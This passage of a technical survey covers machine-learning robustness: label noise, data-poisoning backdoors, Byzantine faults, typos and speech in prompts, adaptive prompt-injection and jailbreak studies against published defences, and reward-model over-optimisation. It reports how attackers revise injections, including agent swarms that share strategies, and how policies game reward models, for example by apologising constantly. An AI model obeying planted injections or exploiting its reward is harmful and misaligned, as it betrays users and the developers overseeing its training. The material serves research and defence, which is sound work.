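Networks trained for long enough memorise wrong labels. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) describes how correct labels dominate early in training and networks fit the wrong ones later, so stopping early helps. Another remedy is a robust loss, which limits the influence of any one example. If a network gives a label a probability of 0.1%, the usual logarithmic loss is 6.9, whereas a loss of 1 minus the probability cannot exceed 1. Such losses can be harder to train with, and many still overfit eventually.

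If developers know how often annotators confuse two classes, they can correct for it during training. For example, if annotators label 30% of huskies "wolf", the training procedure can convert a confident prediction of "husky" into 70% "husky" and 30% "wolf" before comparing it with the label. Developers can also ask people to relabel examples whose labels differ from the network's predictions, although Rolnick and colleagues note that mislabelled examples are hard to tell from difficult ones.

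These methods rely on wrong labels looking inconsistent, but a backdoor is consistent. The trigger always comes with the same response, so the network can learn it as easily as a true pattern. Filters that look for suspicious content are more likely to catch documents full of gibberish, but they would not flag a list of numbers.

Developers can also record where each example came from. This doesn't reveal which examples are poisoned, but once developers find one, they can remove everything else from the same source and retrain. Limiting each source's share of the data is less useful, since a cap of 0.1% would be about 600 times too high to stop 250 poisoned documents in the largest training set. Clarke and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, removing features that identify a source, such as a distinctive template, so that those features can't act as triggers.

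Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. Defenders lack this advantage against altered images.

### Crashed and lying participants

The computers that train a model together may belong to different owners, such as hospitals that don't want to share patients' records. Each owner then sends only a gradient to a server, which averages the gradients.

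Suppose ten participants each compute a slope of 2 for some weight. If one crashes, the server stops waiting and averages the other nine, which still gives 2. If one sends −18, the average is 0 and the weight stops moving. If it sends −1,000, the average is about −98 and the weight moves the wrong way. Engineers call it a crash fault when a participant stops responding and a Byzantine fault when it sends false values. The second name comes from a puzzle about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors.

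False replies are also harder to tolerate than crashes when there is no trusted server and the computers have to agree among themselves. Suppose up to f of n computers may fail, and messages can take any length of time. The group can't wait for more than n − f replies, because the rest may never come. If failed computers only crash, every reply is correct, and the replies only need to come from a majority of the computers to prevent conflicting decisions. If failed computers can send false replies, up to f of the replies received may be false, because the missing ones may be from working computers that are slow. The correct replies outnumber the false ones only if n − 2f is greater than f, which means n must be more than 3f. A group of ten computers can therefore tolerate four that crash, but only three that send false replies.

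A Byzantine fault can also come from an honest owner's chip that silently miscalculates and sends false gradients. The server can guard against both dishonest owners and faulty chips by using the median, which in the example stays at about 2 whatever the tenth participant sends. But small, coordinated shifts across a gradient's many numbers can still add up. The median may also filter out an honest hospital's gradient if its patients have an unusual disease. And it may not stop a participant who trains correctly on poisoned examples, because the resulting gradient can closely resemble everyone else's.

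## Language models: messy prompts and hostile prompts

A trained language model can also fail because of the text it receives. A user may mistype a question or dictate it in a noisy café, and a web page the model reads may contain an attacker's instructions. The average and worst-case definitions of robustness both apply to text, but text has no agreed counterpart to the limit of 8 brightness steps per pixel used for images.

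### Measuring a change to text

Edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions, replacements and swaps needed to turn one text into another, is a poor measure of how much a prompt's meaning has changed. A paraphrase may take fifty edits and keep the same meaning, while removing "not" from "do not delete the file" reverses the instruction in four, counting the space.

Edit distance is also a poor predictor of how much a change will disturb a model. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) changed 15.7% of the characters in test questions. Replacing letters lowered accuracy by 23.8 percentage points, while swapping or doubling them lowered it by 2.4 points. Across 18 kinds of change, the damage depended mostly on how many of the question's original tokens survived. Adding new tokens did much less harm than losing original ones.

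Researchers who study messy prompts usually require only that an altered prompt have the same correct answer as the original. For *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), human annotators and a language model checked samples of altered questions, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the information needed to answer.

Attackers don't have to preserve anything. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to draw out content that the model's developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, somebody else hides instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email. Both kinds of attacker can write almost anything, so tests limit where the hostile text can appear and how many attempts the attacker gets. A common score is

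attack success rate after k attempts = E over tasks of [ max over i from 1 to k of Sᵢ ]

where Sᵢ is 1 if attempt i succeeds and 0 if it fails. A task counts against the model if even one attempt works. Scores for messy prompts usually average over the altered versions instead.

### Typing errors, dialect and speech

Romanou and colleagues altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests. Word-level changes, such as typing errors, extra spaces and missing minor words, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by up to 6.5 percentage points and that of GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, by up to 9.3. These figures use the most harmful type of change for each test, so the average loss was smaller. Stray spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt lowered both models' accuracy by less than two points, but lowered that of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B by 21.6 points. A single type of change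 altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

Hu and colleagues compared typing with speech on five small models. On school arithmetic problems, hitting neighbouring keys by mistake lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, and rewording the question as casual speech lowered it by 5.7. Compressing the spoken question, as some dictation tools do, lowered it by 26.3 points, partly because the compressed version sometimes asked something different. Typing errors did little harm until they affected about 12% of the words. When every word contained an error, accuracy on the arithmetic problems fell by 30 to 40 points.

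That study simulated speech by rewriting text, whereas *Talk2Agent* (Chiba, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used audio to instruct agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent running GPT-5.6-Luna scored 40.8% on 60 tasks with written instructions. With synthetic speech, it scored 24.2% when the Parakeet recogniser transcribed the instructions and 40.8% when Gemini did. On a second set of tasks with human speakers, a Gemini agent's score fell from 61.8% to between 55% and 59%, depending on the recogniser. The usual measure of transcription errors predicted task success only weakly (correlation 0.22). One wrong file name can make a task fail, while several wrong filler words may not matter.

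Background speech is harder for voice agents to handle than other noise. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tested customer-service agents, which completed 38.7% of calls when the audio was clean. Street noise did no harm, with 41.4% of calls completed, but chatter in a café reduced the figure to 27.4%, and a television in the background reduced it to 8.6%. Some agents answered the television as if it were the caller. At least two of the systems ran without noise reduction, so better configurations might raise these scores considerably. Voice agents lag behind text models even without noise. *τ-Voice* (2026) reports that GPT-5 completed 85% of tasks by text, while the best voice agent completed 51% with clean audio and 38% with noise and varied accents.

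Dialect also affects accuracy. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that rewriting questions in Singaporean or African American English lowered the accuracy of older, mostly small models by 5 to 16 points on one test and 7 to 20 on another. The models had answered all of these questions correctly in standard American English. Selecting such questions exaggerates the effect, because a chance change can only turn a right answer wrong. When Hu and colleagues ran identical questions twice, 7.5% of the answers switched between right and wrong.

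### Irrelevant passages and broken tools

A prompt without errors can still contain irrelevant text. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added such text to 11 tests of reasoning, document search, tool use and behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8% without it, 70.8% with a random document, 62.5% with an unrelated chat history, and 48.0% with a passage written to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

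The reported average is a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest scores. The ordinary mean fell less, from 80.2% to 57.0%. The misleading passages lowered accuracy on competition mathematics only from 87.7% to 83.2%, but on one set of questions that required combining facts from several documents, accuracy fell from 87.3% to 37.4%. Models with tools such as search and a calculator scored higher than the same models without tools on clean prompts, but lower when the prompts contained distractions.

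An agent's tools can also fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines fault robustness as resilience to failures such as timeouts and malformed responses. *OccuBench* (2026) injected such faults into simulated professional tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 71.5% of the tasks when its tools worked, but 53.9% when they returned incomplete data without an error message. Visible errors did less harm, since they signal that the agent should retry.

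### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The simplest test of a defence replays a fixed list of known attacks. HarmBench is a standard test for jailbreaks. AgentDojo, a test for prompt injection, gives an agent simple tasks and hides an instruction in the output of one of its tools.

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence they chose a promising method from four families: following gradients, training a language model by trial and error to write attacks, having a language model revise the most promising attempts, and a competition with more than 500 people. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, two defences had success rates as low as 1%, and MetaSecAlign had reported 2%. Adaptive attacks did far better:

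| Defence | Method | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Separates trusted from untrusted text with markers | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
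| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |

The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with it. The success rates for different defences come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues also set no tight limit on computing, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, however much computing it took. They still see some use for detectors, which can stop unsophisticated attackers.

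Projected gradient descent finds errors on images far better than people do. On text, people do better, because words can't change by tiny amounts, so gradients are an unreliable guide. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the human competitors together succeeded in all of them.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, started with a set of injections, most of them found on real websites. Replayed unchanged against seven models, the injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When another model could revise them after each failure, for up to 64 attempts in total, they succeeded on 31% to 95%. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the revised injections succeeded 41% of the time when they only had to influence the answer, and 8% when they had to make the agent change something, such as a file.

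A model that can recognise an injection may still obey it. Chen and colleagues asked models to classify pages as safe or hostile, and separately to carry out tasks on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model obeyed an injection, it had correctly flagged that page as hostile in the classification test. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average. Injections can also disrupt the user's own task. In the same paper, the older GPT-4o-mini's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 77.5% to 62.6% when injections were present.

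By late 2026, the best models resisted nearly all fixed injections, and attacks from a public competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested whether this meant that the problem was solved. They had 16 AI agents search together for injections, sharing notes and their best results. The aim was to trigger a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, so that a model's reluctance to do harm could not hide its readiness to obey the wrong person. The table gives the share of 100 scenarios in which the model resisted every attempt by the strongest attacker:

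| Model | First 150 attempts | Up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |

Kurakin and colleagues switched off the filters that normally surround the Gemini models. In a smaller experiment with the filters on, a weaker attacker with 25 attempts succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the figures for the model without filters probably overstate the risk to users of the finished product.

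### A hundred attempts at 1%

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. After 300 attempts it is 95%. To keep the chance of any success in 100 attempts below 1%, the defender would have to lower the success rate per attempt to about 0.01%.

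Attack success rates of a few per cent are common. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3.2% of attempts succeeded, and the rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. At 3.2%, an attacker who made 22 independent attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

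The same formula applies to accidental failures. If a model fails on 1% of ordinary questions, someone who asks 100 questions also has a 63% chance of at least one failure. But that person gets about 99 good answers and can often ask again when an answer looks wrong. An attacker loses little from 99 failed attempts, and one success may be enough to steal a password. The average failure rate describes the ordinary user's experience fairly well, but it is a poor guide to the attacker's chances unless the number of attempts is also known.

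### When attempts are not independent

If a model always gives the same output for the same prompt, repeating a failed attack won't help the attacker. Most chatbots add some randomness, so repetition can help, but usually less than a new prompt would. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimates that ten varied injections would succeed at least once 99.6% of the time on a very small model, compared with 93.6% for one injection sent ten times. The test was small, and the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap.

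Tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose an attack always works on 1% of tasks and never on the rest. Its average success rate is 1% after one attempt per task and still 1% after 100. Whenever the probability of success varies between tasks, applying the formula to the average probability overestimates the success rate after repeated attempts.

Learning has the opposite effect, since an attacker who studies each failure can make the next attempt more likely to succeed. The figures from Chen and colleagues allow a rough comparison. The middle column below applies the formula for 64 independent attempts to each model's success rate on the original injections:

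| Model | Original injection | If independent | Observed after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 93% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95% |

The formula predicts more than twice the observed rate for Sonnet 5 and less than half the observed rate for GPT-5.5. Sonnet 5 was probably vulnerable on some tasks and very resistant on others, while revising the attacks made them much stronger against GPT-5.5. The fixed test also ranks these two models in the wrong order for resistance to a persistent attacker.

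Attackers can also carry lessons from one target to the next. Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 35% of scenarios over 150 attempts when the strongest attacker started each scenario with no record of earlier successes. It resisted 5% when the attacker could add successful strategies to a shared list as it went along. Defenders can also make the outcome of later attempts depend on earlier ones, for example by suspending an account after several suspicious prompts. This is harder against injections on public web pages, where many people's agents may read the same text.

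### Do scale and longer reasoning help?

Larger models handle messy prompts somewhat better. In the tests by Romanou and colleagues, the worst word-level change lowered the scores of Qwen models by 9.3 points at 4 billion weights and 7.5 at 32 billion. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) also reports that larger models score higher but still lose accuracy, with greater losses on arithmetic than on simple classification.

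Scale alone seems to help less against attackers. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a study of OpenAI's models, reports that increasing model size without adversarial training brings limited gains at best. In the public competition, resistance depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are capable models but resisted almost none of the adaptive attacks in the tests by Kurakin and colleagues. Gemini 4 Argon resisted far more than the earlier Gemini models, but it differs from them in both training and ability, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either.

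Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them write more. How much this helps with messy prompts depends on what makes them messy. Hu and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen3-8B, on 164 arithmetic problems with and without reasoning. Reasoning reduced the loss from mistyped neighbouring keys from 6.8 points to 1.8. It hardly changed the loss from casual speech, which went from 6.4 points to 5.5, and it increased the loss from compressed speech from 27.0 points to 33.5. A model can use reasoning to work out a misspelt word from its context, but not to recover a detail that the dictation tool has removed.

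Romanou and colleagues found a smaller benefit for Claude Opus 4.5 on multiple-choice questions, where step-by-step reasoning reduced the average loss from 2.8 points to 2.4. Lee and colleagues found that when prompts included irrelevant passages, accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. This may be partly because models reason for longer on questions they were already likely to get wrong.

The OpenAI study found that longer reasoning made o1-preview and o1-mini more robust to many kinds of attack, though not all. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) found similar gains in smaller open models, but only while the reasoning stayed hidden. When attackers could see the intermediate steps, longer reasoning made the models less robust. Kurakin and colleagues also found that hiding the steps helps. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 73% of scenarios over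 150 attempts when its reasoning was hidden and 61% when it was visible. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) presents evidence that extra reasoning adds most to models that are already robust, for example through adversarial training, which would make it a poor replacement for that training.

Progress in AI also strengthens attackers, but it doesn't make typing errors harder to handle. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted attack in 79% of scenarios when the attacker used Gemini 3.6 Flash, but in only 31% when the attacker used Gemini 4 Argon.

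## Whether the distinction rests on intent or on search

Someone who computes stickers to fool a sign classifier intends it to fail and searches for a pattern that makes it fail. Fog involves neither intent nor search. Whether adversarial failures are defined by intent or by search, the stickers count as adversarial and the fog does not. The choice of definition matters in cases that involve only one of the two.

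A failure is adversarial under the intent criterion if someone meant it to happen, and under the search criterion if some process selected the input because the model fails on it.

| Case | Adversarial by intent? | Adversarial by search? |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers computed to fool a classifier | Yes | Yes |
| Fog | No | No |
| A language model trained on a flawed automatic score | No | Partly |
| Paint sprayed on a camera lens | Yes | No |
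| A rare failure that turns up because a billion people use the model | No | No |
| Photographs collected because a network misreads them | No | Yes |
| A flipped bit of unknown cause | Unknown | Unknown |

### A search without malice

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Its usual loss for one pair is

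loss = −ln σ( r(preferred answer) − r(other answer) )

where r is the reward model's score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, it is 1.31. The developers then train the language model, which they call the policy at this stage, to write answers that score highly.

The reward model only approximates what people want, and the policy gains from any answer that the reward model overrates. In an example from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A policy could then raise its score by apologising constantly, though nobody wanted it to. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which true quality falls as the reward model's score rises.

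A reward model can be right almost all the time and still cause this. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a penalty of weight c, the policy with the best total score follows

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/c)

Suppose c is 1 and every answer deserves a score of 0. The reward model scores every answer correctly except for one bad kind, which makes up one in 1,000 of the original model's answers and scores 7 instead of 0. Since e⁷ is about 1,097, the bad kind makes up about 52% of the new policy's answers. *CriticHack* (2026) uses this formula to predict which outcomes training will amplify when a reward model judges robots from images. It reports that a good average score hid poor performance on the cases that training amplified.

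### How over-optimisation grows

Measuring true quality takes many human judgements, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. As they optimised policies against the smaller models, the large model's score, which they treated as the truth, rose at first and later fell.

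They used reinforcement learning and also a simpler method, best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. For best-of-n, the true score followed

true score = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d² is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the answer probabilities have moved from the original ones. The constant α represents the early benefit and β the later damage. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the true score peaks at 1 when the reward model picks from about 150 answers, and drops to 0.66 when it picks from 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

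Random error in the scores can't explain the fall. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, an answer that scores 4 points above average is typically 2 points better than average. Picking higher-scoring answers therefore still improves quality, but by less than the increase in score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to policies producing kinds of answers the reward model wasn't trained on. For example, if longer answers are better within the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The fall was smaller with larger reward models. A policy with 6 billion weights exploited its reward model about as much as one with 1.2 billion.

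Gao and colleagues reserve "adversarial" for a policy that actively manipulates its reward model, and they thought their policies were too weak to do this. Their usage is close to the intent criterion. The search criterion is harder to apply, because training selects answers that score highly, and many of those answers are good.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under three conditions, a training step that raises the policy's reward can also raise the reward model's loss, so that ordinary training works as a search for the reward model's errors. One of the conditions is that optimising the policy exposes those errors. This assumes much of the conclusion, so experiments are more informative here.

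Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, compared ordinary over-optimisation with a deliberate search. For the ordinary case, they trained a policy for three times as many steps as gave the best results. For the search, they trained an attacker to write answers that the target reward model scored above average and a second reward model scored very low. Human judges then checked whether the target had really preferred the worse of two answers:

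| Reward model | Ordinary over-optimisation | Deliberate search |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion weights | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 18% | 79% |

The judges saw about 50 pairs for each method, so most of these figures could be off by several points, but the gap is far larger than that. The deliberate search found that one reward model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another did not penalize gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third overrated answers without punctuation. Ordinary training also finds errors, but much less reliably, so the entry in the table of cases is "partly".

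### Robust reward models or fresh feedback?

Researchers disagree about whether reward models need adversarial robustness. Some argue that they do, because the policy will exploit any weakness that training can reach. Others reply that a reward model only has to be right, on average, about the answers that the current policy gives. Once the policy starts exploiting an error, the bad answers appear in the next batch that people judge, and the reward model learns to score them lower. On this view, a less robust reward model just needs more human feedback.

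The amount of feedback needed could be enormous if each correction fixes one weakness and leaves similar ones in place. Image classifiers remain vulnerable after training on huge numbers of attacked images, and human judgements are much more expensive than attacked images. Fresh feedback also helps only if people notice the bad answers. If the judges also mistake a bad answer for a good one, their feedback reinforces the error.

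Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of fresh feedback for reinforcement learning. If the policy covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final true score rises by

β · d · ln k

Going from 10 rounds to 20 therefore adds only as much as going from one round to two. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. Gao and colleagues did not test it, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become very short.

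Retraining a reward model can help even without new human judgements. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports better summaries and chatbot answers after periodically retraining the reward model on its old data, with more weight on examples that resemble the current policy's answers. After Wang and colleagues retrained their reward model on the policy's own answers, that model's average accuracy on six tests rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and the resulting policy's win rate on one chatbot test rose from 51.7% to 54.2%.

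Training the policy directly on the human comparisons, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also describes methods that train this way.

The best evidence for adversarial training comes from Bukharin and colleagues. They added about 1,000 of the attacker's answers to the training data as examples of bad answers, trained a new reward model and repeated the process once. Policies trained with the resulting reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual, although the procedure took three times the computation. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, only rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, so average accuracy reflected almost none of the improvement.

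Other researchers have also found average accuracy to be a poor guide. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), reward models with higher accuracy on a general benchmark tended to train worse policies, while accuracy on the prompts used in training was a better predictor. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the test pairs come from the old distribution of answers, which the policy soon leaves. The advocates of fresh feedback therefore seem right that a reward model needs to be accurate only on the answers the policy produces. But a search can find answers the policy might produce later, before months of training lead it to them.

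### Malice without a search

Suppose someone sprays paint on the lens of a security camera to make the software fail. Where the droplets land doesn't depend on the model, and the same spray would disrupt many other models. The spray is an attack if the distinction rests on intent, but if it rests on search, the spray is a corruption, much like the simulated dirt in the road-sign tests of Temel and colleagues. An engineer can measure the effect by spraying a few hundred lenses and averaging the results, without searching for the worst arrangement of droplets.

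Intent still matters for estimating how often the paint appears. If mud covers each of two cameras on 1% of days, independently, it covers both on only 0.01% of days, so a second camera is good protection against mud. But a vandal who sprays one camera will probably spray the other. A vandal who can see whether an alarm goes off may also begin to search, trying a different pattern every night and keeping whichever one works.

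### A billion uses

Heavy use can expose rare failures without either malice or search. If a model fails on one input in a million and people give it a billion inputs, the expected number of failures is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁹ = 1,000

If the failures are independent, the actual number will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100. An operator may find this as worrying as an attack, but heavy use reveals errors only in proportion to how often they occur naturally, while a deliberate search can find much rarer ones.

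The two situations become the same when people save the inputs that cause failures. If a user posts one of the 1,000 bad inputs online, anyone can submit it again and deliberately cause a failure that used to happen once in a million uses.

### Photographs chosen because a network fails on them

ImageNet-A is a collection of this kind. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), which introduced it, calls the method "adversarial filtration". According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), the makers took unmodified photographs that people had uploaded, ran them through a ResNet-50 and deleted the ones it labelled correctly. They kept 7,500 photographs from 200 of ImageNet's thousand classes. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) reports that the network had given the correct class a probability below 15% in all of them.

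These photographs are adversarial by the search criterion, at least for ResNet-50, but not by intent, because nobody took them to fool a classifier. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) points out that no adversary crafted what makes the network fail on them, and suggests that many contain a texture the network associates with another class.

ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, which limits what a score on it can mean. Suppose two networks are each right on 90% of ordinary photographs and make their errors independently. On the photographs that the first network gets wrong, its accuracy is 0% and the second network's is 90%, although they are equally good. Real networks share many errors, and *Natural Adversarial Examples* found that ImageNet-A's photographs reliably fool other networks too. ImageNet-A is therefore useful for finding shared weaknesses, but it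 can't show how often a network will fail on ordinary photographs, and it can't fairly compare ResNet-50 with other networks.

### A flipped bit of unknown cause

A cosmic ray and a Rowhammer attack can each turn the same stored 0 into a 1. Intent and search both concern how the flip came about, so the stored value alone is not enough to classify it under either criterion.

The position of a flipped bit gives some evidence of whether the flip was deliberate. A random flip in a 16-bit weight hits the top exponent bit one time in 16, while an attacker who wants to do damage might choose it every time. Suppose the attacker does, and accidental flips are 1,000 times as common as deliberate ones. If an engineer finds one flipped top exponent bit, the odds are 1,000 to 16 in favour of an accident, a probability of about 98%. Three independent random flips would all hit top exponent bits only once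 in 4,096 cases. If the engineer finds three such flips, and accidents with three flips are also 1,000 times as common as attacks with three, an attack is about four times as likely as an accident.

This reasoning can fail in both directions. A defective circuit may repeatedly corrupt the same bit position, which looks deliberate. An attacker who can flip only weak memory cells, as in GPUThor, may have to accept less damaging positions, so the errors look accidental.

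The system can restore the weight from a clean copy whatever corrupted it, but the operator's next step depends on the cause. Replacing the memory won't help if another customer's program is flipping the bits.

### How the law draws the line

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, draws the distinction by intent. Article 15 sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those employers use in recruitment. Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance", and its examples include data poisoning and adversarial examples. These quotations are from the European Commission's *Article 15* page, which gives the text before the 2026 amendments.

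Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read paragraph 4 as covering unintentional causes and paragraph 5 intentional ones. They note that the EU's Cybersecurity Act doesn't make this distinction. Legal writers also differ in their terminology. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses "robustness" for resistance to deliberate interference and deals with non-adversarial robustness separately.

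On this reading, paint on a lens would probably come under paragraph 5, although the best test is to average results over many sprayed lenses. A policy that exploits its reward model during development involves no unauthorised third party, so it would come under paragraph 4, if Article 15 covers it at all. The best test for that policy nevertheless includes a search. A developer who always used averages for paragraph 4 and attacks for paragraph 5 would therefore test both cases the wrong way.

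These requirements don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives starting dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. EU lawmakers postponed the dates in 2026, partly because technical standards were late. A system that meets an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. By October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

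Developers therefore have no official figure for how robust a system must be. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist in which developers are to state one numerical threshold for robustness and another for cybersecurity. This at least keeps a failure rate from being used in place of a security test.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning also assumes an attacker. It sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Fog and ordinary over-optimisation fall outside the taxonomy because neither involves an attacker. The taxonomy is more useful than the wording of Article 15 for planning a test, because an attacker's knowledge and capabilities determine what kind of search is possible.

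### Keeping or replacing the distinction

Under the search criterion, the evidence a developer needs depends on whether something selects inputs for failure. If nothing does, the developer needs a failure rate on a stated distribution. About three million independent random tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. Equal confidence that it is below one in a billion would require about three billion such tests. If something does select inputs for failure, the developer has to state a threat model, including the number of attempts, then show that a strong search within those limits finds no failures.

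Intent can't separate adversarial robustness from corruption robustness, because a tester can't measure it and the model receives the same input with or without it. Intent does help predict what happens after the test, since an attacker may respond to improved software with a new method and fog won't. It also matters for deciding who is responsible. These are good reasons for the law to keep considering intent, as long as nobody uses it to choose the test.

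Some researchers would rather merge the two fields. They regard adversarial examples as the worst case of distribution shift, so a model that fails on shifted data will always have errors for an attacker to find. The two problems may share causes, but their tests are not interchangeable, because training on random noise barely helps against adversarial perturbations of the usual size.

A more promising replacement would be a scale that measures how strongly a process selects for failure. A random input would score zero, the worst of 1,000 random inputs somewhat higher, and the result of a gradient search higher still. Probabilistic robustness would describe the low end and adversarial robustness the high end. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence behaves like such a scale, since it is 0 for one answer, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

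The scale doesn't carry over to other kinds of search. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same degree of over-optimisation, and they warn that a tiny, well-aimed change could greatly alter a policy's behaviour while barely increasing the divergence. Until someone finds a measure that works across methods, a developer who reports a robustness test has to describe the search, including how many attempts it made and whether it could learn from the failed ones.
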